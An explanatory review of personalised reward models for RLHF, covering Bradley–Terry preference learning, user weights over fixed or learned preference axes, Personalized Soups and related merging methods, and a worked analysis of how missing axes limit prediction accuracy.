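# Fixed preference axes in personalised reward models, and what they miss

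## What does it mean to personalise a reward model?

A personalised reward model predicts which of two AI responses a particular person would prefer. It is a variant of the standard reward models used to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers usually train it further on human judgements, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score any response, and the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

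Usually, one reward model serves everybody. But Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that an expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question. One person may also want different answers on different occasions. Personalising the reward model means adding the user to its inputs, so that the score depends on the prompt, the response and the person. The difficulty is describing a person to the model. Some designers choose a few properties in advance, such as a liking for expertise, length or a certain tone, and describe each user by those. Others have the model learn its own description from the choices people make.

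### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x,y). Developers commonly build it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single score where it would otherwise output text. Nobody tells the model which scores are correct. People supply only choices, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

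P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give about 73%, because only the difference enters the formula.

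Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. A choice to which the model assigned a low probability therefore moves the scores more than one to which it assigned a high probability.

### When people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency because it predicts probabilities, but it has no term for who is choosing. A shared reward model gives every user the same scores, so those scores have to fit everyone's choices.

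*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with using one reward model for everyone. In its example, 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. Always serving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while alternating between the answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints all users about half the time. Pooling the preferences also hides the disagreement, because a shared model needs a score difference of just 0.04 to reproduce a 51–49 split, and it would learn about the same difference for two answers that nobody could tell apart.

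Barreto and colleagues restate the problem as a game. A player picks one of the two answers, a user arrives at random, and the player wins if the user prefers that answer. The player's best strategy is to pick the majority's answer, which wins 51% of the time. If the player can see who the user is before picking, and every user has a firm opinion, the player wins every time. Knowing the user never lowers the expected winnings, but it doesn't always raise them. If each user is nearly indifferent and picks the first answer 51% of the time, the player wins 51% of the time either way. Pooled data look identical whether users have firm but divided opinions or are each nearly indifferent. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs several choices from the same person, linked by a label that can be anonymous.

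With more than two answers, pooling amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a shared Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to assign any scores. The Borda count depends on how many people prefer a response, not on how much it matters to them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grant less. If, for illustration, 80% of customers gain 1 unit of benefit from the omission and 20% lose 10, the omission wins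 the vote by four to one but leaves customers 1.2 units worse off on average.

### A user as a set of weights

Most of the methods in this field give the personalised score a simple form. An axis is one property of a response, such as its length, that users may like or dislike to different degrees. Write φ(x,y) for the list of a response's scores on all the axes, and w_u for user u's weights, one number per axis. The user's reward is the weighted sum

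r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y)

where the dot means: multiply each axis score by the user's weight for that axis, and add up the results. The axis scores belong to the response and are the same for everyone. Only the weights differ between people.

Take two axes, length and informality, and two responses to one prompt. Response A is long and rather formal, with axis scores (2, 0.5). Response B is short and chatty, with axis scores (0.5, 1.5). Ana likes long answers and cares little about tone, while Ben dislikes long answers and enjoys an informal tone.

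| User | Weights (length, informality) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0.2) | 2.1 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Ben | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.3 | 0.5 | 14% |

Ana and Ben both have clear preferences, and the same formula reproduces them from the same axis scores. A shared model trained on equal numbers of choices from each would predict about a 46% chance of choosing A, which fits neither of them.

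Ben's negative weight matters because some methods allow only weights of zero or more. With a single length axis, such a method can represent a user who cares less about length, but not one who prefers brevity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 60 artificial users, many of them with opposite tastes. With one axis and no negative weights, a model predicted 51% of choices correctly, which is about chance. Allowing negative weights raised this to 89%. Adding a second axis instead also gave 89%, because the model could then use one axis for "more" and the other for "less". The number of axes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights the method allows.

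### Where the axes come from

The formula leaves open what the axes are, and methods differ mainly in how they settle that.

Fixed axes are preference dimensions that designers name before seeing any user's choices. The best-known example is Personalized Soups (2023). With fixed axes, anyone can see how the model represents a user's preferences, such as a dislike of long responses. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object that dimensions chosen in advance sort people into predefined groups and may miss differences within a group.

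Learned axes have no names. The designers decide only how many there will be, and training then fits the axis scores and all the users' weights together so that the weighted sums reproduce as many recorded choices as possible. Barreto and colleagues and Bose and colleagues both use this method. A film-recommendation service can similarly place viewers and films on common dimensions without anyone defining them. Barreto and colleagues stress that the people who supply the choices need not be able to explain them, which suits the many preferences that people find hard to put into words.

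A latent user variable replaces separate axes with a hidden vector, a short list of numbers that a neural network infers from a user's past choices. The reward model takes this vector as input alongside the prompt and the response, as in Variational Preference Learning, and can combine the three in ways that a weighted sum does not allow. The distinction from learned axes is not sharp, since user weights are also a list of numbers derived from past choices. But a learned-axis method usually fits the weights to each user's choices and then uses them in a weighted sum, whereas here one network produces the vector from the choices and another uses it to compute the reward.

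### Testing the predictions

Researchers mostly compare these models by held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in training for which the model predicts the choice correctly. A prediction counts as correct if the chosen response gets the higher score, by any margin, so random guessing would score about 50%. Good models often score closer to 50% than to 100%. In *PEBS* (2026), a shared model with seven billion parameters correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by people whose data it had not seen. Some errors are unavoidable. If a person would choose one response over the other only 73% of the time, even a model with exactly the right probability will be wrong about that pair 27% of the time.

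High accuracy figures deserve some suspicion. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with *LoRe* stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Testing on held-out pairs did not expose the fault because those pairs were formatted the same way. When the researchers formatted both responses alike, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

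It also matters whose choices the researchers hold out. They can hold out some choices made by "seen" users, whose other choices were used in training. The model already has weights for these users and only has to extend them to new prompts and responses, which Barreto and colleagues call intra-user generalisation. Or the researchers can test on "unseen" users, whose choices were not used to train the shared parts of the model. The axes must then suit people who had no part in shaping them, which Barreto and colleagues call inter-user generalisation. A product that gains new customers every day needs inter-user generalisation, and success with seen users does not guarantee it.

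Most methods ask an unseen user to make a few choices before predicting the rest. The axes stay fixed and only the new user's weights are fitted. When the reward is a weighted sum of the axes, this is an ordinary logistic regression with a handful of unknowns. The number of choices varies between studies. Barreto and colleagues tested their model with as few as 10, while *One Adapts to Any* (2026) treated half of its users as unseen and, on one of its two datasets, allowed 50 pairs from each of them. The 64% in *PEBS* comes from a shared model that used no choices from the unseen users. Accuracies on unseen users are comparable only if the models had the same amount of data from each user.

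### Three recurring datasets

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) assembled UltraFeedback, a dataset of 63,967 prompts with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the dataset contains no choices by individual people.

To study individual users with UltraFeedback, researchers have to invent them. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) created one user who always picks the more helpful response and another who always picks the more honest one, then removed the pairs on which the two agreed. A shared model scored 49.84% on the remaining pairs. The filtering guarantees this worst case for averaging, so the figure doesn't show how often real people disagree.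 Even so, published research typically evaluates personalisation methods on simulated users, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X*.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents preferences collected from real people. Its 1,500 participants, recruited from 75 countries in late 2023, held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, with 21 language models. They rated 68,371 responses on a slider, and each rating links to an anonymised profile of the person who gave it. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same message, with the higher-rated one as the choice.

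Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so the data rarely show two people judging the same pair, and the median participant supplied only 19 comparisons. Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has a higher median of 67 comparisons per person, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In total, it has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model to write candidate responses that reflect diverse values, because they had found that responses sampled in the ordinary way tend to share the same values. People who choose between near-identical answers reveal little about how their tastes differ.

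## How do methods with a few fixed axes work?

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for fixed axes, and later papers have borrowed its axes or compared their methods with it. It uses reward models to produce a policy, the field's name for the language model that writes the responses. The goal is for those responses to suit a user.

### Six preferences on three axes

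Jang and colleagues named three axes and wrote two opposed instructions for each.

| Axis | One preference | The opposed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy for a primary-school pupil to follow | Only a PhD student in the field could follow it |
| Informativeness | Concise | Full, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

A user picks one preference from each row, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of user. For example, one type wants short, friendly explanations at primary-school level. The scheme has no type for someone who has no preference on an axis or wants something in between.

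To build the training data, the researchers had Tulu-30B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, write two responses to each of 10,000 prompts while following one of the six instructions. GPT-4, rather than a person, then received the same instruction and chose the response that fitted it better. Each preference pair therefore records what a user would choose if they cared only about that one preference.

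Both responses in such a pair are meant to satisfy the preference, so they may differ only in degree. Reward models trained on these pairs alone were less robust in the next stage. Jang and colleagues therefore added a neutral response and a negative one, and trained on four comparisons per prompt: the better positive response over the other positive one, a positive over the neutral, a positive over the negative, and the neutral over the negative. For the concise preference, the reward model learns to rank two short answers, and also to rank a short answer above an ordinary one and an ordinary one above a rambling one.

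These reward models produce the axis scores φ in the weighted sum, and the user's type determines the weights. Each chosen preference gets a positive weight, and its opposite gets zero. Because the two opposed preferences on each axis have separate weights, no user needs a negative weight.

### Merging the policies

The next stage uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each of the six preferences. Each run starts from Tulu-7B, a smaller model of the same family. The policies take little storage because training leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts only a small set of added parameters, called a low-rank adapter.

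When a user picks three preferences, the system averages the parameters of the three matching policies:

θ_user = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Suppose one parameter has the value 0.30 in the PhD-level policy, 0.12 in the concise policy and 0.06 in the friendly policy. With equal weights, its value in the merged policy is the average, 0.16. Averaging every parameter this way produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the three.

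The system merges the policies, not the reward models, which it no longer uses by the time a user arrives. A designer could try to predict that user's choices by adding up the reward models' scores with the user's weights, but Jang and colleagues did not test such predictions. Adding scores is also safer than averaging parameters. Because a neural network is not linear, averaging the parameters of a "concise" policy and a "friendly" policy does not guarantee a policy that is somewhat concise and somewhat friendly.

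The evidence that merging parameters often works is empirical. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) had introduced the technique a few months earlier in *Rewarded soups*, training one policy per reward and mixing their parameters in proportions the user chooses. They hypothesised that a merged policy scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the separate policies' scores, with the same weights. If one policy scores 1.0 for completeness and another 0.4, an equal merge should score at least 0.7. The hypothesis held in their experiments on text, images and simulated walking, where all the policies started from the same pre-trained network and stayed close to it. It fails for networks trained from scratch, and Rame and colleagues can prove it only approximately and in a simplified setting.

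They also compared merging with training a new policy for every mixture of two rewards, which takes more compute. Merging covered the possible trade-offs slightly less well than separate training in news summarisation, and slightly better on Reddit posts. Their optimality result applies to users whose true reward is a weighted sum of the rewards used in training, and they acknowledge that such sums cannot capture every kind of human preference.

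Merging saves training runs. With m two-sided axes, a designer trains 2m policies and can then serve 2^m combinations of preferences.

| Axes | Policies to train | Combinations available |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

In the original experiment, merging reduces the number of runs only slightly, from eight to six. The reduction becomes large only if merging still works with ten or more axes, which an experiment with three axes cannot show.

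### The comparison with joint training

The main competing method in the paper, Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), trains one policy for all users. The researchers attach three preference instructions to each training prompt. The reward model scores the response once for each instruction, and the average of the three scores is the reward. Training covers all eight combinations of preferences, so the policy can learn to write responses that are both expert and brief, which a single-preference policy never has to do. However, the policy has to be trained on every combination, and adding a new preference requires retraining.

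Jang and colleagues tested both methods, along with four simpler ones, on 50 open-ended prompts for each of the eight user types. For each pair of responses, a judge decided on each axis which response better fitted the user's preference. A win counted 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the response with the higher total won the comparison. The win rates leave out tied comparisons. GPT-4 made 400 comparisons for each pair of methods. The 24 crowdworkers made 240, according to the tallies in the paper's appendix.

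| Method | Average win rate, GPT-4 judging | Average win rate, people judging |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Supervised training on the responses GPT-4 chose | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Preference instructions in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Tulu-7B as it was | 44.0% | 42.4% |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while people ranked Prompted-MORL first. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups 174 times and Prompted-MORL 154 times, while people preferred Prompted-MORL 86 times to 67. Neither result is decisive, because if the methods were equally good and the judgements independent, splits at least this uneven would arise by chance about 30% of the time for GPT-4 and 15% for people. The human averages also differ somewhat from the appendix tallies, which give about 57%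 for Prompted-MORL and 54% for Personalized Soups, but the order is the same. The safest reading is that merging came close to joint training and that both beat ordinary RLHF at following the listed preferences.

The crowdworkers judged only how well a response fitted an assigned preference, not which response they would have liked themselves. The researchers also used the 50 test prompts to decide which version of each trained policy to keep, which probably inflated the trained methods' results relative to plain prompting. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead, ordinary RLHF did best, Personalized Soups and Prompted-MORL stayed near the level of the original model, and plain prompting fell well below it.

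Jang and colleagues also tested adding two new style preferences, "sassy" and "sarcastic", which raised the number of combinations to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. They retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16, but for Personalized Soups they trained only two more policies and kept the old six unchanged. GPT-4 preferred the merged policies in 59.06% of the comparisons that had a winner. No people judged this test, and GPT-4 had already favoured Personalized Soups on the original eight combinations, so the result is better evidence that adding a preference takes little extra training than that merging produces better text.

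The sample outputs show how merging affects individual answers. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the sassy, concise policy for beginners gave an answer with the right tone but the wrong facts, saying that it is neither: "It is a plant! Duh!" The unfriendly, informative policy's answer lost the unfriendliness altogether and ended by offering to help with anything else.

### Other ways to apply the weights

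A method can also act on a user's weights by putting them in the prompt instead of averaging parameters. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained a single model on examples whose prompts include reward values. When the model is used, the desired values go into the prompt. The method needs only supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses, and took about 10% of the computing time of a multi-objective reinforcement learning baseline.

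*MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) also puts the request in the prompt, but lets users ask for a level on an axis, such as helpfulness at level 5 and honesty at level 3. One reward model with a separate output for each axis estimates how likely a response is to belong to each level. During training, the policy gets a high reward when the probability of the requested level is high compared with that level's usual probability. Axes that the user leaves out do not affect the reward.

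The reward model is less accurate when axes have more levels. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, classified 72% of cases correctly when every axis had two levels, but only 38% when helpfulness and honesty had five each. The policy still adjusted to the requested level of helpfulness: as the request rose from 1 to 5, measured helpfulness rose from 2.5 to 3.8. Changing the requested harmlessness, which had two levels, moved the measured score only from 0.72 to 0.77. In the paper's own comparison, MOSLIM scored higher than both Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context on all three axes.

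More recent work keeps a component for each axis but trains the components together. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, gave each objective its own adapter and varied the weights throughout training. The same weights determined how the adapters were mixed to write a response and how much each reward counted in scoring it. The adapters were therefore trained while mixed, unlike the Personalized Soups policies. The method was tested on two tasks, balancing helpfulness against harmlessness and mathematical correctness against following format instructions. On both, it covered a better range of trade-offs than every merging method tested, on all four base models. With one nine-billion-parameter model, moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed the helpfulness score by 1.93, compared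 with 0.30 when the weights were in the prompt.

Other results also count against merging separately trained policies. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained policies at several balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, then merged neighbouring ones to reach the balances in between. Merging helped fill the gaps but did not consistently match training a policy directly for each balance. A user's weights also may not be the right coefficients for merging. Rame and colleagues found that using them directly was close to optimal for image captions, but *RecSoup* (2026) reports that in recommender systems they gave worse trade-offs than learned coefficients.

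### CLIPer and the independence assumption

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, avoid training any policies. They take the six preferences of Personalized Soups and train one small classifier, with 160 million parameters and an output for each preference. While the main language model writes, the classifier estimates for every possible next word how well the text would then fit each preference. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.) The system combines the two models by multiplication:

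P(next word, given the user) ∝ P(next word) × P(preference | text with that word)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the classifier affects word choice, and Su and colleagues mostly used 0.8. Suppose the language model gives "utilise" a probability of 60% and "use" 40%, and the classifier rates the fit with "primary-school level" at 0.1 after "utilise" and 0.5 after "use". Raising each rating to the power 0.8, multiplying it by the word's probability and rescaling gives "use" a probability of about 71%, without changing the language model's parameters.

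For a user with several preferences, the formula multiplies in one such factor for each. This assumes that the attributes are independent, so the probability that a text is both concise and playful equals the probability that it is concise times the probability that it is playful. Under this assumption, six outputs are enough for every combination, and no classifier has to learn the combinations themselves.

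Su and colleagues tested the independence assumption by generating texts for each preference, scoring them with reward models on all six, and computing the correlations. Opposed preferences had strong negative correlations, which does no harm because no user selects both. Most other pairs had low correlations. These results give reasonable support for the assumption for these six preferences, though low correlations do not rule out subtler forms of dependence. The classifier fits the assumption poorly because its six probabilities always add up to 1, so a text that is perfectly concise and perfectly playful cannot score above 0.5 on both. The product of the probabilities is therefore better understood as a steering rule that works tolerably well than as a true joint probability.

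Other lists of axes would fail the check. Tsoi and Dönmez found that, in one model's responses, helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.98 with correctness scores and 0.91 with coherence scores, but only 0.10 with complexity scores. If a designer put helpfulness and correctness on the same list, multiplying their factors would count nearly the same evidence twice and push the text twice as hard in one direction. One axis would be enough for both. Helpfulness and brevity tend to conflict. In the human-rated data that Tsoi and Dönmez used, the more helpful response was the longer one in 77% of the pairs where the ratings for helpfulness and length both differed, so a user who wants a brief and helpful response has to accept a trade-off.

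A weighted sum also assumes that how much a user values one axis doesn't depend on the situation or on the other axes. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that someone may want a professional tone for technical questions and an empathetic one in casual conversation, or may prefer long answers only when the answers are also expert. Most methods still give each user one set of weights for all occasions because anything else is harder to build.

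In tests against Personalized Soups, CLIPer's success depended on the judge. The table averages its win rates over two sets of prompts.

| Preferences combined | Reward model judging | GPT-4o-mini judging |
|---|---|---|
| One (against a single trained policy) | 75% | 41% |
| Two | 68% | 47% |
| Three | 80% | 57% |

The reward model had selected CLIPer's training examples, so its scores partly measure whether the classifier learned to pick what that reward model scores highly. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, played no part in that selection. The results in its column suggest that a policy trained for one preference satisfies that preference better than CLIPer does, but that this advantage disappears as more policies are merged. This may be because averaging dilutes each policy, since with three equal weights each contributes only a third of what it learned.

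CLIPer did less well against plain prompting, winning 53% of comparisons with one preference, 50% with two and 53% with three. Six PhD students who judged one combination of three preferences chose CLIPer 65% of the time. A capable model may need little more than a prompt to follow preferences that can be stated in a sentence.

### The case for fixed axes

Jang and colleagues' central argument is that users should have control, both by declaring what they like and by deciding how much the system learns about them. A declared preference takes effect with the first message, whereas a method that infers tastes must first observe some of the user's choices. Its effect also doesn't depend on how many other users share it, as it would in a shared reward model. A user who selects "concise" gets the concise policy even if few others choose it.

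Developers can also inspect named axes. They can run the concise policy alone and count its words, or check whether the expertise reward model favours technical answers. If a user complains about the tone, the developer knows which setting to look at. Rame and colleagues add a political argument that when a company fixes the balance between competing goals before training, its engineers make that decision for everyone, out of sight. Letting users set the weights afterwards keeps the decision in the open. A company could still limit the range by offering only policies that it has examined carefully. But inspecting each policy separately does not fully reveal how a mixture will behave, as the polite "unfriendly" answer about bananas shows.

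The list of preferences can also grow. Each new preference needs its own data, reward model and policy, but the old policies don't change and different teams can work in parallel. Rame and colleagues note that this would suit organisations whose data must remain private, because each could train its policy separately and share only the parameters. Prompted-MORL loses the advantage of adding preferences separately, and CLIPer partly loses it because its classifier has to learn any new preference alongside the old ones.

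Much of this case depends on users being able and willing to say what they want. Xie and colleagues observe that methods steered by stated preferences need information that ordinary RLHF data do not contain. Picking "concise" from a menu is easy, but few people could say whether concision should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the named axes and the merging but infers the weights. Its method starts every user with equal weights, uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate new weights from the user's choices between responses, and merges the policies with those weights.

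With 100 choices from each simulated user, the resulting models beat an equal-weight merge in 92% of decided comparisons for summaries of radiology reports, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. Ten choices were enough for some improvement on all three tasks. A competing method that allows negative weights did better on each task with the same 100 choices, but it also merges the policies differently, so the negative weights may not be the reason. Inferring the weights requires a history of each user's choices, but the axes keep their names, so a developer can still see what the system has inferred about a user. Inferring them does not help someone whose taste is missing from the list of axes, and Jang and colleagues concede that real people may not keep to predefined preferences.

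## What goes wrong when a user's taste lies off the axes?

If a user cares about something that no axis measures, a weighted sum of the axes leaves it out of every comparison, and some of the model's predictions will be wrong. The number of wrong predictions depends on how much of the user's taste the axes capture, and can be calculated with a short formula under simple assumptions.

### The cost in accuracy

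Given a complete list of the properties that could matter to a user, the difference between responses A and B is a vector d with one entry per property, such as how much longer, funnier or more formal A is than B. The user's true weights on these properties form a vector w. The user prefers A when w · d is positive and B when it is negative.

A model with fixed axes measures only some of these properties. If the properties vary independently, the model's best possible weights are the user's true weights for the properties it measures and zero for the rest. Let v be this vector of weights, and θ the angle between w and v. The model errs whenever w · d and v · d have opposite signs.

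Only the part of d that lies in the plane containing w and v affects either sign. Suppose that the differences between responses are isotropic Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction. Within the plane, d is then equally likely to point anywhere around the circle. The user's preference flips at the line perpendicular to w, and the model's prediction flips at the line perpendicular to v. These lines cross at the angle θ, so the user and the model disagree in two opposite wedges, each θ wide. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the circle's 2π, which gives

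share of pairs on which user and model agree = 1 − θ/π

Coverage, the share of a user's preferences that the axes can express, is the squared cosine of the angle, cos²θ. This equals the sum of the squared weights on the properties the model represents, divided by the sum of all the squared weights.

| Coverage | Angle θ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0° | 100% |
| 99% | 6° | 97% |
| 90% | 18° | 90% |
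| 75% | 30° | 83% |
| 50% | 45° | 75% |
| 25% | 60° | 67% |
| 0% | 90° | 50% |

Small gaps in coverage reduce agreement by a surprising amount. Losing 1% of coverage lowers agreement by about 3 percentage points and losing 10% lowers it by about 10, while a drop in coverage from 50% to 25% lowers it by only another 8.

Suppose a user, Carla, cares equally about ten independent properties, and only three of them have an axis. Her coverage is 3/10, so cos θ is about 0.55, θ is about 57° and agreement is about 68%. The model mispredicts nearly a third of her choices even though its weights on those three axes match hers exactly. Reaching 90% agreement would require axes for nine of the ten properties. If Carla cared three times as much about each property with an axis as about each of the others, her coverage would be 79% and agreement would be 85%. A short list of axes can therefore work well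 for a user if it includes the properties that user cares about most.

These figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that Carla's reward is a weighted sum, that the model has found the best weights, and that she never chooses at random. If she picked her preferred response only 80% of the time, regardless of the pair, the model would predict about 61% of her choices instead of 68%.

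The Gaussian assumption is the least realistic. When properties are correlated, an existing axis can partly stand in for a missing one. For Gaussian differences, the formula still holds if cos θ is replaced by the correlation between the true and predicted reward differences, so the ceiling can be higher than an estimate based on the number of properties. A missing axis does not reduce accuracy if the responses never differ on it. But when two responses score the same on every axis in the model, it can do no better than chance. This may happen often in a system that already writes to the user's chosen length and tone, because its candidate responses will differ mainly in other ways.

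### Five ways to miss

Sometimes no axis matches what a user wants. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that scores responses on criteria tailored to each user, including philosophical engagement, nuance and breadth of ideas. A user who wants an assistant to discuss the philosophical side of a question cannot ask for that by setting expertise, length and tone.

An axis can also combine properties that a user would separate. One style preference in Personalized Soups asks for a response that is "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend". A recently bereaved user may want the friendliness without the jokes, but none of the available preferences offers that. If warmth and humour count equally towards the axis, a user who cares only about warmth is 45° away from it, which limits the model's agreement with that user to 75%. A user who wants warmth and dislikes jokes just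 as strongly is at 90° to the axis, and the model predicts their choices no better than chance.

Two axes with the same one-word name can measure different things. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting examples of six concepts from identical instructions, then computed a direction for each concept from each model's examples. The cosine between the two models' directions for the same concept averaged 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. For "repetition" it was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposed. Sampling noise does not explain the mismatch, because directions computed from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines of 0.85 or more.

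A preference may change with the task. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) found that humour almost never explained people's choices between answers about computer science, but did so far more often for answers about the arts and humanities. Their data do not track individuals across topics, so this could partly reflect different people asking different questions. But suppose one user enjoys jokes in a story and dislikes them equally in a bug report. If both requests are equally common, the best single weight for humour is about zero, so humour barely affects the model's scores for either. *PrefDisco* (2025) therefore begins personalisation by inferring which attributes matter for a given user and task.

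A user's preference on one axis can also depend on another. Suppose David likes technical answers to be long and simple answers to be short. He prefers both a long technical answer and a short simple one to either mismatched combination, which makes four comparisons. A positive weight on length correctly ranks the long technical answer above the short technical one, but wrongly ranks the long simple answer above the short simple one. A negative weight reverses both results. The same happens with the weight on technicality, so a weighted sum with non-zero weights always gets two of the four comparisons right. That is no better than chance, even though length and technicality are both on the list. An extra axis that multiplies them would solve the problem, but a designer with ten axes would have 45 such products to consider.

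Finally, a user may fall between the levels of an axis, as an undergraduate does with the two levels of expertise in Personalized Soups. Adding levels in between is not enough if the reward remains a weighted sum. On a scale of expertise from 1 to 5, a positive weight gives level 5 the highest reward and a negative weight gives it to level 1, so no weight can make level 3 the favourite.

An ideal-point model gives a response less reward the farther it is from the user's preferred position. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) used such a model to predict which statements people would endorse in online political discussions. Replacing the distance with a product of the two positions barely changed accuracy on the participants' own votes (77.6% and 77.9%). The distance version did better, at 81% against 73%, on artificial test cases where a statement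 with the opposite opinion copied the participant's wording. The ideal-point form therefore has a clear theoretical advantage, but the gain on ordinary data may be small.

### Why more choices do not help

With only ten choices from Carla, the model's estimates of her three weights would be rough. This is estimation error, and more choices would reduce it. The errors described above are approximation error, which remains even when the estimates are perfect. After a million choices, the model's estimates of Carla's weights would be almost exact, but it would still predict only 68% of her choices.

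The problem might not be visible in the fitted model. Carla's choices appear partly random because the model doesn't measure the seven other properties that drive them. Another user might care only about the three properties it does measure, but often choose carelessly. With the right amount of carelessness, the two users would produce the same statistics on the three axes, and the fitted model would give both the same moderate probabilities.

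A researcher could tell these users apart by showing them the same pairs again. The careless user would often change their answer, while Carla would repeat hers. This test would show that the axes are missing something, but not what it is.

Collecting more of a user's choices doesn't fix the other kinds of miss either. If a user's taste for jokes depends on the task, more data give a more precise estimate of the average over tasks, which may suit none of them. The extra data help only if the developer changes the model's form, for example by adding an axis or letting the weights vary with the prompt.

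### How many directions do tastes have?

How well fixed axes cover people's tastes depends on how many independent directions those tastes vary in and how much of the variation each direction accounts for. Researchers have looked for these directions in preference data without naming them first.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced Decomposed Reward Models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. Their method uses a language model to turn each response into an embedding, a long vector that represents the text. It then subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and applies principal component analysis to 550,000 of these differences. The analysis finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward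 model that scores a response by how far its embedding lies along that direction. There are as many directions as there are numbers in the embedding, which was 2,048 or 4,096 for two of the language models in the paper.

Few of these directions seem to matter. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on benchmark categories such as humour, storytelling and scientific rigour, and most of the high-scoring ones were among the first 40. With a two-billion-parameter reward model, the best direction for user-friendliness predicted 80% of the choices in that category, compared with 51% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Picking the best of 100 directions on the test data inflates the score, but not by enough to explain the gap, since the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64% on average with about 80 examples.

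Luo and colleagues also combined the directions, giving more weight to those that best predicted a handful of example choices. With five examples per category, this raised average accuracy on one benchmark from 71% to 90%. Using more than 100 directions helped little. But the same procedure reached 85% with 100 random directions, so most of the improvement came from having many directions to choose from. The theoretical argument for principal components is also weak. They assume that the differences average to zero, which removes the consistent gap between chosen and rejected responses that a Bradley–Terry model mainly learns from. For small scores and weight vectors of a fixed length, their approximation then favours the directions with the least variation, not the most.

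The method finds the directions in which responses differ, and these may not be the directions in which people disagree. Its training data mix human choices with GPT-4's, and it doesn't use information about who made each choice. The "users" in the tests are benchmark categories. The result suggests that a few dozen directions can separate many kinds of preference, but it doesn't show how many would be needed to describe a population of real people.

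### Features found in human feedback

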